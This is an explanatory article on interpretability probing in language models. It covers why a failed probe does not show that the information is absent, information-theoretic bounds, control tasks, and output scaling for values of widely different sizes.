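# Why a probe's failure to read a value does not show that the model lacks it

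## What a probe is and the choices that decide its score

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as the value of a number or the part of speech of a word, from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents, but a probe can fail to read a property that the network does represent. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained four kinds of probe to read the first digit of a sum from the same activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One kind stayed at low accuracy in every layer, while the other three reached about 92%. Since all four used the same activations, the low accuracy was due to the kind of probe.

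In the critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that classes became steadily easier to separate deeper in the network.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

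A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Gemma's tokeniser, the program that cuts up the text, splits numbers into digits, so "327+471=" becomes eight tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector it received. The first update, from a component called attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second comes from a small network that works on each token's vector separately.

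A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer, and the numbers in it are called activations. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the eight tokens of "327+471=" give 208 hidden states. In a model of this type, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states of the first three digits contain nothing about 471. Sun and colleagues used hidden states from the equals sign, the last token before the answer.

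What a layer computes depends on the model's weights, the numbers set during its training. Researchers keep these weights frozen while they train a probe, because otherwise the model might learn the property during the experiment. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models describes four steps: running the model on labelled inputs and saving the hidden states, freezing the model, adjusting the probe's own parameters until its predictions fit the labels, and testing the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used to train it. This test is needed because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples and still be useless on new ones. Sun and colleagues used 70% of their 800 sums for training and the other 30% for testing.

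### The linear probe and the baseline MLP

Write *h* for a hidden state. A linear probe that gives one number computes

ŷ = w · h + b

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 3, 2) and b = 4, the prediction is 2 − 3 + 1 + 4 = 4. To choose among classes, such as the ten digits, a linear probe computes a separate weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Both versions are linear probes because their raw outputs are weighted sums, although Sun and colleagues use the term only for the version that predicts a single number.

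The usual standard of comparison for a specialised probe is a baseline MLP. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a plain neural network with one or two hidden layers between input and output. With one hidden layer it computes

ŷ = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The inner part, W₁h + b₁, is a set of weighted sums (512 in the MLP that Sun and colleagues used). ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, and W₂ and b₂ combine the results into the output. Without ReLU, the two steps would reduce to one weighted sum, and the MLP would be a linear probe.

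For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number h that takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, and the property of interest is its distance from zero, which is 3, 1, 1 and 3. No straight line fits these values, and the best a linear probe with one output can do is output 2 every time. An MLP with two hidden units can compute ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), which equals that distance exactly. This flexibility requires more parameters. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, the linear probe has 4,097 parameters and an MLP with 512 hidden units and one output has about 2.1 million.

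Training works the same way for both. The training program measures the probe's error on the training examples with a formula called the loss, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. For numerical outputs, the loss is usually the mean squared error. For classes, it is usually cross-entropy. To compute it, the program converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

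### Mean squared error, R² and accuracy

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. In an example from the documentation of *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a function in the scikit-learn software library, the true values are 3, −0.5, 2 and 7, and the predictions are 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1 in size, so the mean squared error is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.375. Whether that is good depends on the spread of the true values. Mean squared error also depends on the unit, and is 10,000 times as large when the same errors are expressed in centimetres instead of metres.

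R² removes this dependence by comparing the probe with a constant guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

In the example the denominator is about 29.2, so R² = 1 − 1.5 / 29.2 ≈ 0.95. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. R² has no lower limit, and if the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1, it is −3. Held-out R² is R² computed on examples outside the training set, and it gives the share of the variance in those examples that the probe's predictions explain.

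Classification accuracy is the share of examples for which the probe predicts the right class. If the true digits are 4, 7, 7, 2 and 9 and the probe predicts 4, 7, 1, 2 and 8, its accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. The two errors count equally, even though 8 is closer to 9 than 1 is to 7. Accuracy also needs to be compared with that of guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common digits and 50% for two equally common classes.

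### The chain of choices behind a score

Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model under study, the model's training data and the probe's training data. Each of these involves several decisions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that probe results are sensitive to details such as the labels and the token positions. Six decisions matter when a probe is used to read a numerical value, and a mistake in any of them can produce a low score.

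Building a probe begins with choosing the target, which is the quantity that the labels record. For an addition problem, the target might be the correct sum or the answer that the model is about to give, and these differ whenever the model makes a mistake. The choice of target can change the score. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) probed a model for the next number in a series. The mean squared error was 0.006 when the target was the mean of the model's possible answers and 0.015 when it was the answer the model gives by always choosing the most likely token. If the labels record a quantity that the model does not compute, the probe can miss a closely related quantity that the model does compute.

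A probe's score also depends on the layer and token it reads. A probe on the plus sign of "327+471=" cannot read the sum, because the model has not yet reached the second number. Other mistakes are less obvious. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) studied whether probes can find the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong, but in about half of the cases the hidden state saved for the final step came from an earlier step. A value that is present at one token or in the late layers will seem to be missing if the probe reads a different token or layer.

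The function class is the set of formulas the probe can use, such as all weighted sums or all MLPs of a certain size. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) points out that every probe architecture imposes an assumption about structure, and advises using visualisations and prior hypotheses to choose one. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) argues that the research goal should determine how flexible the probe is. A linear probe is a good choice for testing whether a weighted sum can recover a value, but it can give the same low score for a value that lies along a curve as for one that is missing.

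Output parameterisation is the form of the probe's answer, which can be the raw value, its logarithm, a class, a series of digits, an angle, or an order of magnitude together with a scaled value. It is easy to confuse with the function class. In the experiment on Gemma, the failed probe and one of the successful probes both computed weighted sums, but the failed probe had to output the digit as a single number, while the successful one scored each of the ten possible digits. If the hidden states place the ten digits around a circle, a separate weighted sum for each digit can classify them all correctly, while a single weighted sum gets many of them wrong.

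The loss and the training determine which function from the probe's class the researcher gets. Under mean squared error, a 10% error on the value 10,000 counts a million times as much as a 10% error on the value 10, so a probe can lower its loss while neglecting small values. A simpler probe can also do better when data is limited. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a study of bias in language models, linear probes made 69 of 72 possible detections with small samples, against 53 for MLPs and 46 for support vector machines, another flexible kind of classifier. A probe trained on too few examples or with a badly chosen loss can score low even when the same architecture, with better training, would recover the value from the same hidden states.

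The last choice is the metric. Researchers often accept the default, which in scikit-learn is accuracy for classifiers and R² for models that predict numbers. Suppose the true values are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and a probe predicts 2.6, 4.6, 6.6 and 8.6. Its R² is 0.93. But if the researcher rounds the predictions to whole numbers and counts exact matches, its accuracy is zero, and a probe that tracks the value closely appears to have found nothing.

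Ferreira and colleagues count the probes in a full study by multiplying the number of representations, targets, probe types and training settings. Ten layers, two targets, three probe types and five training settings make 300 probes, and a single reported failure is the result of only one of them.

### Four claims that a low score does not separate

Early papers often went straight from a low score to absence. Belinkov quotes one from 2018, by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Barez and colleagues now list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because the probe may simply not be expressive enough. At least four different claims are in play:

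- This probe did not read the value.
- No probe of this family can read the value.
- The information is not in the hidden states.
- The model does not use the value.

A failed probe experiment directly shows only that one trained probe did not recover one target on one set of held-out examples. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* accordingly concludes that the tested probes do not recover the faulty step, but that the hidden states may still carry it.

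A claim about a probe family covers far more than a claim about one trained probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines a probe family as a set of functions that share a form and differ in their parameters. For example, all linear probes from 4,096 activations to one output form a family, with a member for every setting of the 4,097 parameters. Training picks one member by its fit to a limited number of examples, so ruling out the whole family requires showing that the best member would hardly have done better than the trained one. This is easier for a linear probe under mean squared error, where the best fit to the training data can be calculated exactly, than for an MLP, where training can settle on a poor solution.

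If a hidden state contains no information about a value, then no function of that state, however complicated, can help predict the value. Knowing the state would leave the probability of each possible value unchanged. A low score from one family of functions does not show that other families would also score low.

Whether the model uses the value depends on what its later layers do with the hidden state, and finding out requires an intervention. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform its task. Much of the information a probe can read fails that test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) identified features that a probe relied on but the model apparently did not, because altering them changed the probe's output but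 not the model's behaviour.

In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one input into the model's run on another and see how the output changes. Bau Lab describes the reverse case, in which a linear probe does no better than chance at reading a property, but patching strongly affects outputs that depend on that property. The copied hidden state must then have carried something relevant in a form the probe could not read.

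Steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state to push the model towards a task, is weaker evidence of this kind. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 of them, steering worked although the model's own output layer could not read the correct answer from the intermediate hidden states. An MLP probe could read it in 5 of those 10, so those 5 were false negatives, where one method missed a value that another could find. The other 5 are unresolved. The added vector comes from outside, so successful steering shows that later layers respond to it but not whether the original hidden state held the answer.

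If information is missing from a hidden state, every family of probes will fail on it and the model cannot use it from there. But neither the failure of probes nor the model's not using the information shows that it is missing. Even an intervention with no effect does not prove that the model ignores a value, since, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy or another pathway can keep the behaviour unchanged.

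## What a low probe score proves and what a more powerful probe adds

We can use information theory to say exactly what a probe's score shows about a hidden state. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a value Y, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the hidden state. If Y is a digit with ten equally likely values, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information I(Y; h) is how much knowing the hidden state h reduces this uncertainty. It is zero when the hidden state doesn't help predict the digit and about 3.32 bits when the hidden state determines it.

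### The score as a lower bound

Computing the mutual information directly would require the true probability of every digit given every hidden state, which nobody knows. A probe supplies estimates of these probabilities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the probe's cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y | h) + estimation error

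H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that would remain after a perfect use of the hidden state. The estimation error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy therefore cannot be lower than H(Y | h). Since I(Y; h) equals H(Y) − H(Y | h), it follows that

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

If a probe for ten equally likely digits has a cross-entropy of 3.0 bits, the hidden state contains at least 0.32 bits of information about the digit. A cross-entropy of 3.32 bits or more gives a lower bound of zero or less, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. A probe that ignores its input and gives each digit a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 3.32 bits whether the hidden state holds no information about the digit or determines it completely.

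The bound holds for the average over all possible examples, so researchers estimate it on held-out data. Most software computes the loss with natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For example, a uniform guess among ten digits has a loss of 2.30, or 3.32 bits.

Cross-entropy also penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a probe picks the right digit half the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.9991 and each other digit 0.0001. Its accuracy of 50% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but its cross-entropy is about 6.6 bits, so the bound is negative. If the probe picked the same digits from the same hidden states, but gave each choice a probability of 0.5 and divided the rest equally, the cross-entropy would fall to about 2.6 bits and the bound would rise to 0.74.

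A stronger or better trained probe can lower the estimation error and so raise the bound. But the remaining error is unknown, so a low score does not show how much the probe missed.

### When a linear probe is blind

For linear probes there is an exact condition under which the score is zero. Take a single activation X and a numerical target Y. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error has the slope

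slope = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and Var(X) is the variance of X. If the covariance is zero, the best-fit line is flat, so it predicts the mean of Y for every example and R² is zero. The best linear probe on a whole hidden state also predicts the mean and has an R² of zero when every activation has zero covariance with the target.

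Zero covariance does not mean that the variables are unrelated. Let Y = X², and let X be symmetric around zero. Then

Cov(X, X²) = E[X³] − E[X] · E[X²] = 0

where E stands for the average. Both E[X³] and E[X] are zero because each positive value cancels the matching negative one. If X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, Y is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and the best linear probe with one output predicts 2 every time. Yet X determines Y, so the activation carries all 1.52 bits of Y's entropy. An MLP with four hidden units can fit the five points exactly.

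The result depends on the examples as well as the code. If X takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, Y is still X², but the best straight line has an R² of 0.92. A linear probe can therefore have a high R² on one range of inputs and an R² of zero on another.

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), a paper on removing a chosen concept from hidden states, proves the matching theorem for classes. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every class. Equivalently, each activation has zero covariance with each class label, where the label is 1 for members of the class and 0 for other examples.

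The theorem concerns convex losses, such as cross-entropy, for which the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average loss. Replacing each hidden state with the average for its class therefore cannot increase a linear classifier's loss. If the class averages are all equal, every example then gets the same prediction, so some constant guess does at least as well as the classifier did. The proof also shows that if the class averages differ, a small change in the weights can lower the cross-entropy.

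The theorem does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose X values of −3 and 3 belong to the class "large" and −1 and 1 to the class "small". Both classes have an average of zero, so training with cross-entropy pushes the weights of a linear classifier to zero. But the linear rule "large if X is above 2" classifies three of the four values correctly. A linear probe's loss can thus be no better than that of a constant prediction, even though another linear classifier has an accuracy of 75%.

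The LEACE method changes hidden states as little as possible while making the class averages equal. Afterwards, no linear classifier trained with a convex loss can find the concept, but the hidden states may still encode it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that an MLP may recover a concept after such an erasure, and therefore also tests erased data with nonlinear classifiers.

In a real hidden state with thousands of activations, exact blindness is unlikely, because a small covariance between the value and a single activation gives a linear probe some signal. Very low scores are more common, and a more flexible probe can show whether the linear probe missed something. In Nadaf's steering study, putting a trained linear map before the model's output layer made the answer readable in only one more of the 72 cases, while an MLP recovered another five.

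### Why information from the prompt is almost never missing

Even the failure of a very flexible probe rarely means that the information is absent. The reason lies in the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. For any function t,

I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing data can lose information about a value but cannot add any. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt, so they cannot hold more information about the value than the prompt does. If different prompts always give different hidden states, the prompt is also a function of the hidden state, so both hold the same amount of information about the value.

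Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2020 by assuming that no two hidden states are identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this assumption for the kind of transformer used in most language models in their 2025 paper *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* ("injective" means one-to-one). Their theorem concerns the hidden state of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt.

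For any two different prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The model's operations are smooth enough that this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a line on paper has no area. Some weights give the two prompts different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. This remains true after training by gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, because the training steps cannot map a region with volume into a set without any.

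Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six language models and found no two alike. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no match among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Their algorithm SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without an error. It used the hidden states of all tokens at one layer and, for each position in turn, tried tokens until one produced the matching hidden state. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone remains an open problem.

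The guarantee applies to idealised models that store numbers with unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that it may fail when training clips weights or gradients or uses low-precision updates. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, no two prompts shared a hidden state at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits, mainly in the deeper layers. A model is also one-to-one, and therefore invertible, only for the inputs it can actually receive, because several transformer operations can send different vectors to the same result (*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, 2026).

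Within these limits, a hidden state can almost never strictly lack a value that the prompt determines. In "327+471=", the hidden state at the equals sign determines both numbers, and therefore also their sum, product and the prime factors of the product. This does not apply to hidden states at tokens before the second number, or to values that the prompt leaves open, such as the outcome of a later coin toss.

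Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This is right for functions of the prompt and the last token, but it is little evidence of what the model has worked out. Their theorem also covers an untrained network with random weights, which has not learned to add. Even the text "327+471=" determines the sum. Finding that the hidden state contains the information therefore doesn't show that the model represents the sum. A more useful test is how easily the sum can be extracted from the hidden state.

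### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much a limited predictor can extract. Let V be a family of probes. The usable information is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the family V can reach when predicting Y from the hidden state h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without h. The difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h) equals the mutual information between Y and h if V contains every possible function. It can be much lower if V is a smaller family.

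The main example is encryption. An encrypted message and the original hold the same information in the ordinary sense, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted version contains almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption increases the usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, under which processing cannot increase mutual information, because decryption only makes existing information easier to use.

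A language model's layers can also make information easier to read. The early hidden states at the equals sign may identify 327 and 471 without having the sum in a form that a simple probe can read, while later layers may put it into such a form. An increase in usable information from one layer to the next is evidence of this change, even though the total information about the sum stays the same.

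R² is a special case of usable information. Suppose V contains linear probes that predict a bell curve of fixed width around a weighted sum. The usable information then equals the variance of Y times the R² of the best linear probe, measured over all possible examples. In the example with Y = X² and symmetric X, X contains 1.52 bits of information about Y, but a linear probe can use none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear code contains much information but a given family of probes can use little of it.

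How much of a hidden state a probe reads can matter as much as the kind of function it computes. Suppose a bit x is stored using two cells. The first holds a random bit r, and the second holds r if x is 0 and the opposite of r if x is 1. Either cell alone gives no information about x, but the two together determine it. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (2026) compares storage schemes of this kind. With one scheme, a reader can find any bit by checking a single cell. With another that uses the same total storage, a reader who can check only a limited number of cells is wrong half the time.

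Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the likely error of the estimate. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. It also grows with the complexity of the family, so larger families need more data. This is one reason a linear probe can outscore a large MLP when data is limited.

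### Simple probes, powerful probes and control tasks

A stronger probe gives a tighter bound, but a flexible probe can compute the value itself. Suppose the hidden state at the equals sign contains 327 and 471 in readable form, but not their sum. An MLP trained on enough examples can learn to read both numbers and add them. Its success then shows that the sum can be computed from the hidden state, but not that the model has computed it.

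Restricting a probe to be linear prevents it from computing some values itself, but not others. If one weighted sum of the activations gives one number and another gives a second number, adding the two sets of weights produces a linear probe for their total. But if the two numbers vary independently around zero, their product has zero covariance with both, so no weighted sum of the two can predict it.

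Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score could come from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. A word kept its label wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

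| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained only 0.1 points on the real task but more than 20 on the random labels. Its high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that ELMo encoded parts of speech, since the probe could have learned much of the task word by word. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units cut almost no accuracy and made the probe more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not help the MLP. Hewitt and Liang did find MLPs more accurate at identifying which word in a sentence another word depends on. The MLPs reached 92% to 94%, against 89% for the simpler probe, and remained more accurate even after tuning for selectivity.

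Current studies design controls for the other cues a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer correctly when copied into another run. Hidden states from earlier positions in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Nadaf likewise trained a second MLP on shuffled answers and tested both MLPs on inputs not used in training.

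Pimentel and colleagues disagreed, arguing that mutual information does not distinguish a probe that learns the task from a hidden state that encodes it, because in both cases the label can be predicted from the hidden state. They therefore recommended the probe with the highest performance, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on the mutual information. They compared each score with that of a probe given only the identity of the word, rather than with a score on random labels. For parts of speech, Google's language model BERT gave higher estimates than this baseline in only five of eleven languages.

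They recognised a problem with their position. If the hidden states hold exactly as much information as the sentence, a perfect probe would get the same result for every model that gives different sentences different hidden states, and we would learn nothing about any of those models from it. They concluded that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Control tasks are also an imperfect test of how much a probe learns by itself. Each word's random label is still a function of the word, and the hidden state usually identifies the word, so a probe can recover the label from the hidden state. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem for a method that gives the probing task to a language model as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap, called selectivity,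 was the smallest of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested that this method learned the least by itself.

Another solution is to measure directly how hard the labels are to extract. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov did this in 2020 with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Labels that the probe has to memorise need many more bits than labels that follow from the hidden states in a simple way. In a case cited by *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

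Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same architecture as a model component if the aim is to learn what that component could extract. They built a probe in the form of an attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and trained it to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. English sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, while a more constrained version, modelled on earlier probes, extracted only 23 and so underestimated what an attention head could read.

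The trained probe shows what such a component could do with suitable weights, but BERT's own attention heads, with their actual weights, did not produce anything close to grammatical trees. The paper leaves open whether the model uses the information, perhaps across several heads.

By this principle, a single weighted sum should not be the standard for reading numbers from the middle layers, because the model's next layer contains an MLP with thousands of hidden units, which can compute functions that no weighted sum can. A linear probe with one score per class is a close match for the final layer, where the model uses a linear map to turn the hidden state into a score for each possible token.

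The choice of probe also depends on the claim. A simple probe with a control gives better evidence that a model has computed a value, because the probe is less able to do the computing itself. A simple probe is weaker evidence that a value is missing, since it cannot detect many of the ways a model could store one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares an MLP with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer, and treats a large gap in accuracy as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the MLP might have computed the answer from other information, so a control is needed before the gap can count as evidence of how the model encodes the value.

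A control can reduce the weight given to a high probe score, but it cannot make a low score show that the model lacks the value. A powerful probe's failure rules out more than a linear probe's, provided that training found a nearly optimal probe in the family. However, some function of the last token's activation can compute any value that the prompt determines, so a powerful probe that fails there was limited by its size, training or data. The model's later layers may easily compute the function that the probe missed.

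### When every probe fails

After one probe fails, researchers can try others, but they disagree about what a long series of failures shows. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman compares probes to people following clues in a scavenger hunt. An adult can surely follow any clues a child can, but a child's failure does not mean an adult would fail. A single failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information. Yetman recommends trying many kinds of probe and considers it strong evidence of absence if they all fail, though later findings could still overturn that conclusion.

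*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an observer by the pairs of inputs it can tell apart. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, their hidden states must differ. If it gives the same output, the hidden states may still differ, because a probe can give the same output for different states. A probe can therefore prove that a distinction is present, but it can prove absence only if it preserves all the information in the hidden state it reads. A linear probe with one output loses much of that information because it reduces thousands of activations to one weighted sum, and it gives the same output for every hidden state with the same sum.

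A group of probes can separate every pair that at least one of them separates, so a new probe adds something only if it separates a pair that all the others merge. Twenty linear probes that differ only in their random starting weights may learn nearly the same function, in which case their failures are little more evidence than a single failure. A probe built for a different way of encoding numbers, such as a circular code, can add more than all twenty.

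The two views are compatible once the claim is stated precisely. Yetman's criterion for information is mutual information above zero, and injectivity all but guarantees this at the last token for a function of the prompt. Failed probes cannot outweigh that proof, however many there are. Repeated failure can support the narrower claim that the value is not there in a form that the tested probe families, or components like them, could use. The evidence for this claim can be strong without being a proof.

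Failed probes are stronger evidence that a value is absent when they were more likely to find it if it were there. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a value is present in usable form, and uses a probe that would find it 80% of the time if present and never succeeds if it is absent. After one failure, the probability that the value is present falls to about 17%. After three failures by independent probes of this kind, it falls below 1%. But if all three probes miss the value in the same cases, it stays at about 17%. Estimating the 80% detection rate requires a positive control, which is a test on a value known to be in the activations.

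According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a negative result from an experiment that alters a model's activations supports only the conclusion "not established". The same applies to probes, because a value could lie in a part of the hidden state that nobody tested or in a code that none of the methods could detect. Nadaf's five unresolved cases, in which steering worked although even the MLP probe failed, fit this description.

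## Raw, logarithmic and class-based outputs for values of very different size

Even a suitable type of probe trained on the right hidden state can fail to read a value because of the form its output has to take. The risk is greatest for quantities that span many powers of ten, such as prices, distances or the figures in financial news.

### Squared error on raw values

Suppose a probe predicts 0.022 and 8,800 when the true values are 0.02 and 8,000, so both predictions are 10% too high. The errors are 0.002 and 800, and the squared errors are 0.000004 and 640,000. The second squared error is 160 billion times the first, so the small value has almost no effect on training.

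R² has the same bias. If the true values are 0.02, 2, 200 and 8,000, a probe that predicts 8,000 correctly and 50 for the other three has an R² of 0.9994, although it does not distinguish 0.02 from 200.

Using raw values as the target can also make a probe look worse than it should. Suppose one activation holds the base-10 logarithm of the value exactly, and the values are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The best linear probe for the raw value has an R² of 0.58 and predicts about −1,975 when the true value is 1. If the powers of ten continue to 100 million, R² falls to 0.36. A linear probe for the logarithm has an R² of 1 in both cases. A researcher who tried only the raw value would wrongly conclude that the activation carries the number weakly.

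An MLP could learn the curve from logarithm to value, but large targets also disturb its training. The classic analysis comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling the size of the targets doubles the updates to a network's last layer and quadruples those to the layers below. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers from 0 to 1,023 into ordinary values, and inserted the number 65,535 once every 1,000 examples. Plain gradient descent worked best with a small step size, which limited the damage from the rare large target but also meant that the network hardly improved on the other numbers.

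Their remedy was to normalise the targets. The network learns

z = (y − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the targets and σ their standard deviation, and the loss is the squared error on z. Since rewards arrive during training, the method, called Pop-Art, keeps updating μ and σ, and adjusts the last layer each time so that the predictions stay the same. In the binary test it allowed a step size ten times as large. On 57 Atari games, the typical size of the updates varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by less than two with Pop-Art.

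A probe's training labels are all available in advance, so a researcher can compute μ and σ once. Normalising the labels with them makes training more stable, but it does not help the probe read small values. Both errors in the first example shrink by the same factor, so the larger still counts 160 billion times as much as the smaller. If a linear probe's best fit is computed exactly, normalising the target leaves R² unchanged.

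### What the logarithm changes and what it costs

Log-scaling replaces the target *y* with log₁₀ *y* and uses the squared error on that scale. Both predictions in the example are then off by log₁₀ 1.1, or about 0.041, so each squared error is about 0.0017. A prediction that is off by a given factor gives the same squared error whatever the size of the value.

The drawback of a log scale is that tiny differences near zero become large errors. If the true value is 0.0001 and the prediction is 0.01, the two differ by less than 0.01, but the squared error on a base-10 log scale is 4. Predicting 800,000 for a true value of 8,000 gives the same error. If the smallest labels consist mostly of rounding error or noise, a log-trained probe may fit that noise and predict the other values less accurately.

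Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm at all, so log-scaling needs a special rule for them. Some researchers simply replace zeros. In *Predicting impurity spectral functions using machine learning*, a 2020 physics paper, zeros in one input became a number ten times smaller than the smallest in the dataset. A more general solution is a signed logarithm, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, call symlog:

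symlog(y) = sign(y) · ln(1 + |y|)

The probe predicts symlog(y), and the inverse, sign(z) · (e^|z| − 1), turns its output z back into a value. Symlog is still used for data with rare extreme values, for example in *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures* (2026). *Return-based Scaling* (2021) gives a square-root alternative, sign(y) · (√(|y| + 1) − 1), which compresses large values less.

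Symlog is almost a straight line close to zero, so for values well below 1, squared error after symlog is much like raw squared error. In the example with 0.02 and 8,000, the error on the larger value still counts about 2,400 times as much, compared with about 19 million times with the square root. Dividing *y* by a small constant *c* before taking the signed logarithm reduces the imbalance, and with *c* = 0.001 the two errors count almost equally. But then mistaking 0 for 0.02 counts as much as getting a large value wrong by a factor of 21.

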